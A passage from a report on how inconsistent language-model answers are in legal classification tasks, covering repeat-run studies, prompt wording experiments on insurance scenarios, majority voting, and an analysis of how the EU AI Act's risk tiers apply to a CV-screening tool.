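| 99% | 98% | 95% | 82% |
| 95% | 91% | 77% | 36% |
| 90% | 82% | 59% | 12% |
| 70% | 58% | 17% | 0.1% |

Five runs catch most questions with a 70–30 split, but when reversals are rare (p = 0.95), they fail to reveal the instability 77% of the time.

The number of runs therefore affects any count of unstable questions. On at least one of the split appeals, GPT-4o gave nineteen answers for one side and one for the other. A random five of those twenty answers would omit the odd one 75% of the time, and the question would be counted as stable. The researchers would probably have found more unstable questions with 100 runs, and Suzuki's counts, which come from five runs a day, would probably have been higher with twenty.

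Extra runs make the estimate of average disagreement between two runs more precise without pushing it up, so it is a better figure for comparing studies that used different numbers of runs. For a question with two possible labels, the average disagreement is 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a run gives one of the labels. At p = 0.95, it is 9.5%.

### Steady totals and changing labels

Some researchers repeat a test and report only how much the overall score changed. In *LAMUS*, Wang, Pobbathi and Chen (2026) had LLaMA-3-8B, a small open-weight model, sort sentences from Texas criminal appeals into six types, such as facts, legal rules and conclusions. This task is a weak stand-in for legal classification because the labels describe the text and carry no legal consequences. Over ten runs with different seeds, accuracy on the 647 test sentences ranged from 73.72% (477 correct) to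 75.58% (489 correct), with a standard deviation of 0.56 percentage points.

The score was clearly reproducible, but the labels behind it may have been less so. Two runs that each get 483 sentences right and 164 wrong would both have an accuracy of 74.7%, whether they miss the same 164 sentences or a completely different 164. If the errors were completely different, 328 sentences, about half the test, would be right in one run and wrong in the other.

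The small spread makes that extreme case unlikely, provided that the sentences vary independently. A sentence with probability q of getting the right label on each run adds q(1 − q) to the variance of the total number right. The chance that it is right on one of two runs and wrong on the other is 2q(1 − q), which is twice as much. A standard deviation of 0.56 points is about 3.6 sentences, which gives a variance of about 13. Two runs should therefore differ on about 26 sentences, or 4% of the test.

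That estimate is rough because ten runs do not measure a spread precisely, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 13%. The estimate also leaves out sentences that change from one wrong label to another, because those changes do not affect accuracy. Wang and colleagues list testing the consistency of the model's sentence labels across runs as future work.

An average can also understate how unstable the answers to a particular question are, because the changes may be concentrated in a few questions. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) covers a non-legal task, in which models grade the output of other models. At temperature zero, GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts had an average flip rate of 7.9%, but 22 of the 29 questions produced no flips and one had a rate of 50%.

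*Privacy Washing* (Brackin, 2026) gives the clearest example of a total that stays steady while the items counted in it change. Brackin built a system that looks for contradictions within companies' privacy policies, such as a promise not to sell personal data alongside a description of sharing it with advertisers. Some models extract the statements, and a panel of three models votes on each suspicious pair. The system confirms a contradiction when at least two of the three vote for it, and flags any company with at least one confirmed contradiction.

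In January 2026 the system flagged 15 of 123 companies, or 12.2%. Brackin ran it again in August with the same similarity threshold for sending pairs to the panel, and it flagged 16 companies, or 13.0%. At most nine companies were on both lists. Raw agreement is therefore at most 89%, most of it on companies that neither run flagged, and Cohen's kappa is at most 0.52. Both runs gave an estimate of about one company in eight with a contradictory policy, but the result for a particular company often changed.

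Brackin replaced all three models on the panel and two of the three that extract the statements, so this was not a repeat of an identical question. Some of the January results also relied on leftover pairs of statements that a newer filter excluded in August. Brackin notes that the variation under an unchanged set-up has not yet been measured. The design itself makes the flags fragile, because seven of the fifteen companies in January had only one confirmed contradiction, and a single changed verdict would have cleared each of them. Nobody has checked the verdicts against those of human experts, so it is also unclear which list is more accurate.

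### When the model chooses the issues

In the split appeals and the car-accident case, the researchers had already chosen the question the model had to decide. In practice, a model often has to identify the legal issues from the facts first. Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, measured how much this step varies. They used DeepSeek V3 to split Italian tax-court judgments into separate legal issues and list the laws and cases the judge relied on for each. One such issue was whether a new snail farm could deduct the VAT on a tractor before it had sold any snails.

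The researchers ran the system twice on the same 50 judgments, with the same prompts, temperature zero and a fixed seed. The first run found 78 issues and the second found 83, but only 63 issues appeared in both. To measure the overlap they used the F1 score, which for two lists is twice the number of shared items divided by the combined length of the lists:

F1 = 2 × 63 / (78 + 83) = 78.3%.

The two runs found the same issues in 30 of the 50 judgments. For the 63 issues that both runs found, the F1 score for legal citations was 73.2%, and on seven of those issues the two runs had no citation in common.

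Two tax-law experts who independently read 20 of the judgments agreed with each other more closely than the two runs did, with F1 scores of 88.1% for issues and 97.1% for citations. The gap on issues could be partly due to chance, because with only 20 judgments the 95% interval for the experts' score runs from 79% to 98%. The gap on citations is much larger, but the comparison favours the experts. Both experts listed citations for identically worded issues, whereas the two runs often worded an issue differently, which can change the relevant citations. The researchers also compared the runs before filtering out invented citations, which differ between runs.

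The model's runs agreed with each other about as well as they agreed with the experts. On the same 20 judgments, the model's F1 scores against the experts were 73% to 84% for issues and about 74% for citations. Piccioli and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent disagreement with the experts is random variation in the model. A researcher who compared only one run with an expert could easily mistake this variation for a consistent difference between their interpretations of the law.

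Extracting issues leaves the model more room to vary than choosing a label does. The prompt asked for the main issues, "typically one or two", so the model had to decide which ones counted as main. The system also records which side won each issue, which is closer to a classification, but the repeat-run comparison covers only issues and citations. A missed issue can still change a label. If one run covers whether the CV tool is profiling applicants and another does not, that difference alone could easily lead to different tiers for the tool.

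### Taking a majority vote

A common remedy for unstable answers is to run the question several times and keep the most frequent one. Suppose again that each run returns the favoured label with probability 0.7. A vote of five returns that label if at least three runs do, which happens with probability

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 ≈ 0.84.

Two separate votes of five runs give the same label 73% of the time, compared with 58% for two single runs. A vote of fifteen runs would raise the chance of getting the favoured label to 95%.

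Voting helps least where the model is most divided. If the favoured label has a probability of only 0.55, a majority vote over five runs returns it 59% of the time. Raising that to 84%, which five runs achieve when the probability is 0.7, takes about 100 runs. Enough runs can make even this answer look firm, but the model is still just as divided on each run.

Voting makes the model's usual answer more likely whether or not it is correct, so a more repeatable label is not necessarily a more correct one. A vote of five raises the chance of a correct answer from 70% to 84% if the model favours the right label, but lowers it from 30% to 16% if the model favours the wrong one.

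Across a batch of questions, the benefit of voting depends on how often the model's favoured label is right. Suppose a model splits 70–30 between two labels on every question. If its favoured label is right on 80% of the questions, single runs will score 62% and majority votes of five runs will score 70%. If the favoured label is right on only half, both will score 50%. On the split appeals, where the models agreed with the courts about half the time, voting would have made the answers much more consistent but hardly any more accurate. On GPT-4.1's Wyoming cases, voting would have changed nothing, because every vote would have picked the wrong state.

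Combining votes from different models can help if they make different mistakes, but the result then depends on which models vote and how many votes are needed. In the January run of Brackin's system, the Google model voted "contradiction" on 6.5% of pairs and the OpenAI model on 16.4%. Only 12 of the 32 contradictions Brackin reports were unanimous among the three models, and requiring unanimity would have flagged eight companies instead of fifteen.

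## Experiments that change the wording or the set-up

Researchers have also run experiments that change the request, because repeating an identical question cannot reveal prompt sensitivity. Some of the most thorough experiments arose from a dispute among American judges and legal scholars about whether chatbots can accurately define ordinary words.

### A judge asks a chatbot about landscaping

In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, a landscaper wanted the insurer to pay after a child was hurt on a trampoline the landscaper had installed for a family. One disputed point was whether installing it counted as "landscaping". Courts often give such words the meaning ordinary people would give them. According to Colorado Lawyer's *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts*, this is the long-standing rule for insurance policies in Colorado, for example, and expert opinion does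 not settle the meaning.

Kevin Newsom, one of the federal appeals judges in *Snell*, agreed with the result but wrote a separate opinion in May 2024 about asking chatbots, "What is the ordinary meaning of landscaping?" The court decided the case on a quirk of Alabama law concerning the landscaper's insurance application, not on the chatbots' answers, as the law firm Pillsbury explains in *AI Tools Spark Debate Over Insurance Policy Interpretation*. Newsom tried the same method in *United States v. Deleon*, where the question was whether someone who threatens a person with a gun has "physically restrained" them.

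Newsom's main argument was that models learn from a huge range of writing, from novels to comment threads, and so can predict how people ordinarily use a word. In *Deleon* he gave them a more modest role, supplementing dictionaries and other traditional tools.

Critics replied that the answers depend too much on how the questions are worded. In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) made small edits to Newsom's two questions and got contrary answers. They were looking for edits that would do this, so their result is evidence that a determined lawyer could find one, but it does not show how often small edits change the answer.

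The legal scholar Jonathan Choi ran a larger experiment, with 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes. Choi measured how much the models' relative probabilities for the two possible answers varied, and found considerable prompt sensitivity across several models. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), which defends the use of models, objects that Choi reports this spread but not how often the verdict flips. Paraphrasing that moves the probability of "covered" between 60% and 95% never changes the verdict, while paraphrasing that moves it between 49% and 51% does, even though the spread is much smaller.

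Claude 3.5 wrote the paraphrases, and some changed the wording of the dispute substantially, so a different answer might occasionally have been correct because the facts had changed.

### Nine ways to ask about one insurance claim

*Prompting from the bench* avoids both difficulties. Its researchers counted verdicts and wrote the alternative phrasings themselves, without changing the facts. They took 138 short scenarios from an earlier study of human readers. In one, a car accident damages a driver's GPS device, and the insurance policy covers "car accessories (while in or on the car)". In each prompt, they asked the model to consider how ordinary English speakers would understand the key term, and then asked whether the claim was covered.

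The researchers tested 15 models. Eight were Llama models from Meta, in four sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters. Each size came in a base version, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests. The others were two versions each of OLMo 2 and Gemma, one Ministral model, GPT-2 from 2019 and a 2023 version of GPT-4. The researchers read each verdict from the probabilities of the first token, comparing the total for "yes", "Yes" and "YES" with the total for the same forms of "no".

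The table gives the nine phrasings in shortened form. For each scenario and model, one verdict had a majority across the nine. The last column shows each phrasing's share of the answers that went against that majority. An even split would give each phrasing 11%.

| Phrasing | Meaning of "yes" or "A" | Share of minority answers |
|---|---|---|
| Is John covered, yes or no? | covered | 3% |
| Is John covered, no or yes? | covered | 5% |
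| Is John not covered? | not covered | 8% |
| Do you agree that John is covered? | covered | 8% |
| Do you agree that John is not covered? | not covered | 17% |
| Do you disagree that John is covered? | not covered | 21% |
| Do you disagree that John is not covered? | covered | 15% |
| A. Covered. B. Not covered. | covered | 14% |
| A. Not covered. B. Covered. | not covered | 8% |

Only 9 of the 2,070 scenario-model pairs gave the same verdict under all nine phrasings. Five of these came from GPT-4, three from the instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama, and one from Ministral. Coin tosses would have produced about eight unanimous pairs (2,070 × 2 × 0.5⁹), so the total is hard to interpret on its own.

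Some of the models' answers probably did not depend on the scenarios at all. A model that always answers "yes" and always picks the same letter will split five to four on every scenario, because "yes" means "covered" in four phrasings and "not covered" in three, and the same letter means opposite verdicts in the two lettered lists. The smallest instruction-tuned Llama split five to four on 129 of the 138 scenarios, and under the plainest phrasing it answered "covered" every time. Two other models also gave a single verdict to all 138 scenarios under that phrasing.

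GPT-4's verdicts were clearly not random. On 68 of the 138 scenarios, at most one of the nine phrasings went against the majority verdict, whereas coin tosses would agree that closely on only about five. But on 133 scenarios, at least one phrasing gave the opposite verdict to the majority. A party to the dispute could therefore nearly always have found a phrasing that gave the answer it wanted, a practice the researchers call "prompt shopping".

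### Negation and newer models

The phrasings that caused the most trouble look like trick questions. They may test how well a model handles negatives and reveal little about its legal judgment. The researchers acknowledge that even people find "Do you disagree that John is not covered?" hard to process.

One check left out the four phrasings most likely to change a verdict, which were the two "disagree" forms, the negated "agree" form and the first lettered list. Under the remaining five, 699 of the 2,070 combinations were unanimous, or about a third. For GPT-4 the figure was 92 of 138, or two thirds. The objection is therefore partly right, since awkward wording explains much of GPT-4's inconsistency, but GPT-4 still changed its verdict on the other 46 scenarios.

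Negation doesn't explain everything either. "Is John not covered?" produced about as many minority answers as "Do you agree that John is covered?", which contains no negative. The two lettered lists contain the same two statements, yet the first produced many more minority answers than the second. The smallest base Llama had the most unanimous results under the five milder phrasings, with 109 of 138. It, too, answered "covered" to every scenario under the plainest phrasing, so its consistency is no evidence that it can tell which scenarios are covered.

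Difficulty reading negatives would also affect legal classification, because rules and exceptions often contain them. The US Supreme Court, for example, has had to interpret an immigration rule with a condition of the form "not A or B". With the CV tool from earlier in this report, a user might ask a model whether the tool is high-risk or whether an exception makes it not high-risk. A model that treats these as different questions could put the tool in two different tiers.

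The stronger objection concerns the age and type of the models. The researchers chose models with little training beyond the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text, because Newsom's argument depends on the amount of text a model learns from. None of the 15 models reasons before answering. A follow-up by Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider (2026) tested GPT-5 on similar scenarios with fewer phrasings. According to *Prompting from the bench*, GPT-5 was fairly robust to rewording when it reasoned first, but its answers still did not track human judgments well. The figure of 9 in 2,070 is therefore weak evidence about the models a company would use today.

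More reasoning does not always improve answers. *When Reasoning Becomes Overthinking* tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on whether clauses in German employment contracts were legal, and found that performance fell as the models put more effort into reasoning. Gubelmann and Hongler (2026), in *Too Fast, Too Shallow*, found that some non-reasoning open-weight models did better on constitutional questions than open-weight reasoning models. In Posner and Saran's simulated war-crimes appeal, asking GPT for a decision without reasons made no qualitative difference. These results suggest that anyone using a model for legal work has to test different amounts of reasoning on the task at hand.

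### Do the answers match what people think?

If a model is used as evidence of ordinary meaning, its answers should resemble those of ordinary people. In the earlier study, more than 1,300 Americans judged the same insurance scenarios, and each scenario received about 30 answers on average. *Prompting from the bench* compared the models' probabilities with the share of people who said "covered".

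GPT-4's probabilities matched people's answers most closely. Under the plainest phrasing, they accounted for 60% of the variation in those answers across scenarios (R² = 0.60). The largest instruction-tuned Llama reached 52%, and no other model exceeded 27%, even under its best phrasing. When the researchers used the human answers to choose the best cut-off for GPT-4's probabilities, it predicted the majority view on 83% of the scenarios, compared with 61% for always answering "covered".

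In one scenario, a sculptor fills an upstairs bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and paint damages the walls. The policy covers a sudden flow of water from "an internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered", but only 17% of people did. The prompt told GPT-4 to consider how people understand "internal source", and a bathtub inside the house seems to qualify. The human participants were asked only whether the policy covered the claim, and many may have noticed that paint is not water. Some of the gap between people and models may therefore come from the different questions rather than from a failure to understand ordinary English.

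Nor did the people face nine phrasings, so the experiment cannot show how much their answers would have changed.

David Hoffman and Yonathan Arbel, who helped start the debate, argue that models need not be perfect to be worth using, only harder to misuse than the alternatives. Judges already rely on intuition and dictionaries, and they can choose which dictionary to quote. In *Traditional and Computational Canons*, Martínez (2025) compared models with judges on questions from real cases and found that the models predicted how people read the text about as well as the judges did. GPT-4 matched the majority of laypeople on 78% of the questions, and on 83% of those with a clear majority. *Prompting from the bench* accepts that this agrees with its own results, but considers an error rate of around one in five too high for a court.

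Other researchers have found that models reproduce patterns in lay judgment that differ from legal doctrine. In *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), models judging negligence gave more weight to social norms than to economic considerations, as people do, but exaggerated the effect. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared people and models on 25 questions about what is reasonable. The models' typical answers were mostly close to people's, but their answers varied less and leaned more towards governments and companies. In an insurance dispute, a lean towards companies would favour the insurer. Nearly uniform answers would hide whether ordinary people disagree about what a word means, which is part of the evidence.

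Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, argue that a persuasive answer doesn't prove the model reached it in a principled way, because a model can write convincing legal prose without doing the legal reasoning. This objection applies to Newsom's original method, which relied on the chatbots' explanations seeming sensible. It applies less to Martínez, who checked the models' answers against people's.

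*Generative Gap Filling* argues that users can measure a model's uncertainty and decide when to trust it, which is probably the best argument for the models. A judge could ask a question in several phrasings and report all the answers. If the answers agreed, and the model had matched people's views on similar questions, they would be modest evidence of ordinary meaning. With only one phrasing, the judge could not tell whether the wording had decided the result.

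### Eight set-ups with the same score

Yorke's eight GPT-4o configurations for sorting parliamentary questions differed in parts of the set-up other than the wording of the question put to the model. The default gave the model a description of each topic, an explicit coding rule and six worked examples, and asked for structured output. Another left out the examples, two asked for reasoning, two added information about the period or the speaker, one relied on the topic descriptions, and one let the model answer in free text.

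The eight configurations were about equally accurate against the human coders but gave conflicting labels on 24.3% of the questions. On 215 questions (17.9%), the model agreed with the coders under some configurations but not others. A team that compared only the accuracy scores would have had no reason to prefer one configuration and would not have known that its choice would change so many labels.

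Models with nearly equal scores in published rankings can still disagree on many questions. In October 2026, the top two models in Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), a ranking on legal reasoning tasks, scored 88.56% and 88.51%. If they made none of the same mistakes, they would disagree on about 23% of the questions.

Some of Yorke's labels would have changed even if the set-up had stayed the same. The other configurations each differed from the default on 5.0% to 11.6% of labels, compared with 2.78% for unchanged repeats. Changing the set-up therefore seems to change about two to four times as many labels as repetition alone. However, Yorke ran the eight configurations in April 2026 and the repeats in September, using a model name that the provider could point to a newer version, so the two sets of runs may not have used quite the same model. There were originally 17 configurations, but Yorke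 lost the raw outputs when a cloud environment was deleted, and usable labels and scores survived for only eight.

Yorke then kept only the questions on which every configuration agreed, a common way of making such a system look reliable. This left 908 of the 1,199 questions with complete results. The labels did not change, but the default configuration's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0% because the selection had removed hard questions, including half of those about public lands.

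Disagreement between configurations is still a useful but incomplete warning. On the 291 disputed questions, the default matched the human coders only about 40% of the time. But across all questions, about 365 of the default's labels differed from the coders', and every configuration agreed on 191 of those. A reviewer who looked only at disputed questions would have missed just over half of the mismatches.

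Many organisations instead send a case to a person when the model's score for its answer is low. Yorke simulated this by flagging every output with a score below 0.99. In the default configuration, this rule flagged 36.0% of outputs, and 83.6% of the rest were correct. With a chain-of-thought prompt, it flagged only 0.9%, and 68.7% of the rest were correct, almost the same as for all outputs. Across the eight configurations, the share flagged ranged from 0.9% (about 11 questions) to 41.0% (about 490).

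This does not show that reasoning made GPT-4o more confident in its labels. The score was the highest probability the model gave to any valid topic code at one chosen token. When the model reasoned first, that token could come before the final answer, so the score may have measured something else. An organisation that used such scores to decide which labels to review could easily make the same mistake and review too few.

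The software used to test a model can also change its results on legal tasks. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested models on 11 construction-insurance scenarios in which one exception leads to another. An early version of the paper reported that GPT-5.3 got 3 of the 11 right, but the score rose to 7 after a correction to the harness, the program that runs the test. A later version withdrew a score of 7 for GPT-5.4, run with little reasoning, because a new run got all 11 right and no saved script could reproduce the old figure. The scores are imprecise with so few scenarios, but the harness error still made GPT-5.3 look much worse in the early version.

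Yorke's task was to code parliamentary questions by policy topic. The labels have no legal consequences, and many questions belong to more than one topic, so the 24.3% figure is not an estimate for AI Act risk tiers. Choosing between configurations by their scores alone carries the same risk in legal classification.

### One contract question among seventeen

A company that classifies a product usually has several questions for a model and has to decide whether to ask them all at once. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, measured how this choice affects contract review. They used ContractNLI, a set of contracts in which people have labelled each of 17 statements (for example, that the contract allows confidential information to be copied) as supported, contradicted or not mentioned. This task is closer to legal classification than sorting parliamentary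 questions is, but the labels describe what a contract says and do not by themselves decide anyone's rights.

Nine of the ten models were language models. The tenth, Jev, is a "decision model" from TypeSafe AI. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) explains that such a model receives a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option without writing any text. This removes the random variation that builds up as a language model writes out its reasoning, but Jev's answers can still change between runs. *Typed Decision Models* (2026) cites a test in which 4 of 510 labels changed when the identical test was repeated.

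*Same Scores, Different Decisions* has 14 authors, none of whom lists an affiliation with TypeSafe. Two list a firm called Quantell Capital, and the main text contains no statement of interests. The results do not favour Jev in any case. It was the cheapest model, but all seven commercial language models were more accurate than Jev at labelling every statement in 123 contracts.

For the main experiment, the researchers picked one statement in each of 30 contracts and asked about it in four ways:

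- The model saw only that statement.
- It saw all 17 statements but had to label only the chosen one.
- It had to label all 17, with the chosen one first.
- It had to label all 17, with the chosen one last.

They sent each request three times, which gives 90 pairs of answers for each comparison. The table shows how many answers changed for some of the models, with the net change in correct answers in brackets.

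| Model | Seeing 17 statements instead of 1 | Labelling 17 instead of 1 | Chosen statement last instead of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 4 (+4) | 1 (−1) | 0 (0) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 (−2) | 3 (+1) | 3 (+3) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 (+1) | 6 (+4) | 3 (+1) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7 (+6) | 7 (0) | 10 (−4) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 (+5) | 6 (+3) | 14 (−10) |

Changes in opposite directions often cancelled out. When Terra had to label 17 statements, three wrong answers became right, three right answers became wrong, and one wrong label replaced another, so its score did not change. Order had the largest effect on Haiku, whose accuracy on the chosen statement fell by 11 percentage points when that statement came last. Terra's result for order is harder to interpret because it returned its labels in alphabetical order regardless of the instructions in the request.

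Some of these answers would have changed even if the request had stayed the same. To separate this variation from the effect of changing the request, the researchers ran a second experiment with four of the models. They compared twelve answers to one version of the request with twelve answers to a mix of all four versions. Sonnet 5 gave the same label every time on 29 of the 30 statements when the request stayed the same, but on only 23 when it varied. The drop is 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 7 to 37. A test that used only identical requests would have made Sonnet look almost perfectly consistent. Its average accuracy would not have revealed the problem either, because it was slightly higher with the mixed requests. Jev gave the same label every time on 29 of the 30 statements, whether or not the request varied.

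Jev's consistency was less valuable than it looked. The researchers gave the same four models one statement from each of the other 93 contracts, again with twelve mixed requests.

| Model | Same label all twelve times | Wrong all twelve times |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 84 of 93 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77 of 93 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76 of 93 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72 of 93 | 8 |

When Jev gave the same label all twelve times, the label was wrong in one case out of five, compared with about one in twelve for Sonnet. Jev's answers also all matched more often than Sonnet's, so a user who treated matching answers as proof would have trusted Jev more often and been wrong more often.

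Errors like these are also why majority voting barely changed accuracy. Zhang and colleagues calculated that taking the majority of three answers would have changed accuracy by between −1.0 and +1.1 percentage points, depending on the model and the sample. None of the changes was clearly different from zero. About 74% of Jev's wrong answers on the 93 contracts, and 42% of Sonnet's, were on statements that the model got wrong all twelve times.

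In 13 of Jev's 17 persistent errors, the contract did not mention the point, but Jev answered that the contract contradicted the statement (eight cases) or supported it (five). The same error would be risky with the CV tool. If the supplier's documents do not mention whether the tool profiles applicants, the company needs to find out, but a model that treats missing information as a "no" would answer every time that the tool does not profile them.

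## How models and compliance tools sort AI systems into the EU AI Act's risk tiers

Whether the CV tool profiles applicants is one of seven questions that decide its duties under the AI Act. The Act doesn't number them, but its structure suggests this order:

| Step | Provision | Question | CV tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Articles 2 and 3 | Is it an AI system, and does the Act cover its provider? | Very probably |
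| 2 | Article 5 | Does it do something the Act prohibits? | No |
| 3 | Article 6(1), Annex I | Is it a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside check? | No |
| 4 | Article 6(2), Annex III | Is its purpose on the list of high-risk uses? | Probably |
| 5 | Article 6(3) | Does one of four exceptions apply? | Disputed |
| 6 | Article 6(3) | Does it profile people, which rules out every exception? | Disputed |
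| 7 | Article 50 | Does it trigger a transparency duty? | Probably not |

### From scope to the list of high-risk uses

According to the text marked up by Osborne Clarke, the Act covers any provider that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. To count as an AI system, software must infer from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. The CV tool probably does this, because CV layouts vary and a model has to work out which dates belong to which job. If applicants typed their dates into a web form and a fixed formula found the gaps, the company could argue that it had no AI system to classify.

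Many of the prohibitions have conditions and exceptions, and a system exempt from a prohibition is usually high-risk instead. For example, an employer may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, but the European Commission's draft guidelines generally treat the same software as high-risk if it serves a medical or safety purpose.

The product route covers an AI system if it is a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party check before sale. The European Commission gives robot-assisted surgery as an example. The four exceptions do not apply to this route.

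Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, such as education, employment and law enforcement, but only the specific uses named under each area count. A system's intended purpose decides whether it has one of those uses, and the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents together define that purpose. According to the European Commission, a company cannot rely on terms of service that exclude high-risk uses if its advertising promotes them. A system with a listed use stays on the list even if a person makes the final decision, although human involvement can help to show later that an exception applies.

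Classification also depends on who uses the software. The Commission's draft leaves out tools that help candidates tailor their own CVs to a vacancy, because the candidate, not the employer, controls them. If the company sold its gap finder to applicants so they could explain their gaps before applying, the same code would probably not be high-risk.

When recruiters use the tool, it analyses job applications, which is a listed use. The Commission reads that phrase broadly, but says software that only displays an unaltered employment history may fall outside the list. A tool that produced only the table of dates might therefore not need an exception. Elsewhere in the draft, however, the Commission places similar descriptive work, such as sorting degrees into standard categories, under an exception. The tool is "not high-risk" in either case, but only a company that relies on an exception has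 to document and register its reasoning. A test that scores only the final label would not detect this difference.

### Where readers part on the CV tool

The four exceptions cover systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of finished human work, detect patterns in earlier human decisions, or prepare for an assessment. Only the procedural and preparatory exceptions could apply to the CV tool, because the tool runs before a human has assessed anything.

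One argument for an exception is that the Act's explanatory text lists turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. The table of dates fits that example. The closest match to the flag in the European Commission's draft is software that checks applicants' professional accreditations against official registers. It reports "confirmed" or "not confirmed" and passes any problem to staff, and the Commission considers it exempt. The Commission also exempts software that warns a manager when a fixed-term contract is about to end. Both programs, like the CV tool, flag a fact and leave the decision to a person.

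The Commission, however, wants the exceptions read narrowly. It considers a tool high-risk if it searches for candidates using the recruiter's criteria, such as years of experience, and produces a shortlist. The CV tool produces no shortlist and leaves every applicant in the table. But a recruiter with 500 applications could hide the flagged rows with one click, and the Commission treats analysis as filtering in practice if it influences who reaches the later stages.

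The accreditation example is also less similar to a gap flag than it looks, because a lawyer needs bar membership to do the job, whereas an employment gap matters only for what a recruiter might infer from it. The Commission also tells classifiers to consider the risk of discrimination, and a gap flag would probably fall more often on people who took time off to raise children. A defender of the tool could reply that the recruiter draws the inference and would have seen the same gap in an ordinary CV.

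Readers can disagree about whether the tool does profiling for the same reason. It processes personal data automatically, so it is profiling if its purpose is to evaluate applicants. The Commission says that sorting people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling, because it depends on the purpose of the sorting. One reader will see the flag as sorting applicants by length of gap, while another will argue that the only reason to sort them that way is to evaluate them.

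Small changes to the product would make its classification clearer. The tool would almost certainly not be high-risk without the flag, but almost certainly would be if it ranked applicants by the length of their gaps. It would also be high-risk if the brochure promised to "spot unreliable candidates", because evaluating reliability would then be part of its stated purpose. A model given only the technical documentation would not have that information, so two employees who supply different documents about the same tool could get different answers, each correct for the documents supplied.

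The Commission also assesses linked AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals. If the company sold the CV tool with a program that ranks candidates, and the ranking used the tool's flags, the tool would lose any exception it had on its own.

Lawyers also describe the exceptions differently. The Commission treats the four conditions as a complete list and requires no separate assessment of how risky the system is. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) describes them as signs that a system poses no significant risk, and notes that the Act has no general criteria for deciding whether it does. The Commission's approach should be easier to apply consistently, because whether a task is procedural is a narrower question than whether a system is risky. But the Commission also wants the conditions read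 in light of whether the system materially influences decisions, which brings back some of the broader question. A model given only the text of the Act might well approach the exceptions differently from one that also has the draft guidelines.

### One product in two tiers

Transparency duties apply on top of the high-risk duties. The Commission's draft mentions AI that scores job applicants' spoken answers while talking to them through an avatar. Such a system is high-risk because it evaluates candidates, and its provider must also make sure applicants know they are dealing with a machine. The CV tool probably triggers no transparency duty, because applicants never interact with it.

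The EU AI Act's high-risk and transparency duties can apply to the same system, which is a problem for any test that allows only one label. If a model calls an avatar interviewer "high-risk" in one run and "subject to transparency duties" in the next, a test with four mutually exclusive tiers would record a contradiction and mark one answer wrong, although both sets of duties apply. Gasiola and colleagues leave "limited risk", the usual name for the transparency tier, out of their list of risk levels because legal scholars have argued that it is not a separate level. A better test would ask separately whether the high-risk duties apply and whether the transparency duties apply.

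Prohibited systems are simpler to classify, because once a system meets all the conditions of a prohibition, nobody needs to ask whether it is also high-risk.

### Draft guidelines and changing dates

The examples that matter most for the CV tool come from draft classification guidelines that the European Commission published on 19 May 2026 and may still change. The Act had required the guidelines by 2 February, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission extended its consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. If the Commission drops or rewords the example about unexplained employment gaps, the best answer for the CV tool could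 change.

The dates have moved too. The July amendments come from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, and took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The timeline from European Parliament Research, updated in October, gives these dates:

| Date | What starts to apply |
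|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The prohibitions added in 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

Without the delay, the high-risk duties would have started in August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for products. They were postponed partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready. The transparency duties mostly kept their original date. Piñeiro (2026), in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*, reports that the Commission published separate guidelines on them on 20 July, less than two weeks before they began to apply.

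The new prohibitions cover AI that generates intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. An app that makes fake nude pictures of real people therefore moved into the prohibited tier on 2 December 2026, although the app itself had not changed. A model trained on older texts of the Act could easily give the outdated classification every time it was asked, unless it was given the amended version.

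The Act's prohibitions can be counted as nine or ten, so a model that answers "nine" in one run and "ten" in another may be right both times. The European Commission's list has nine because it counts the additions as one. The amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* lists them as two separate points in Article 5, which makes ten.

Some changes affect only one step. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the EU's machinery regulation moved from one section of Annex I to another, so AI in machines will come mainly under machinery law. The Commission can also add uses to the high-risk list and change the exceptions, and the Act provides for a yearly review of the list. Any record of a classification therefore needs to include the version of the rules used.

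### A benchmark of 339 invented systems

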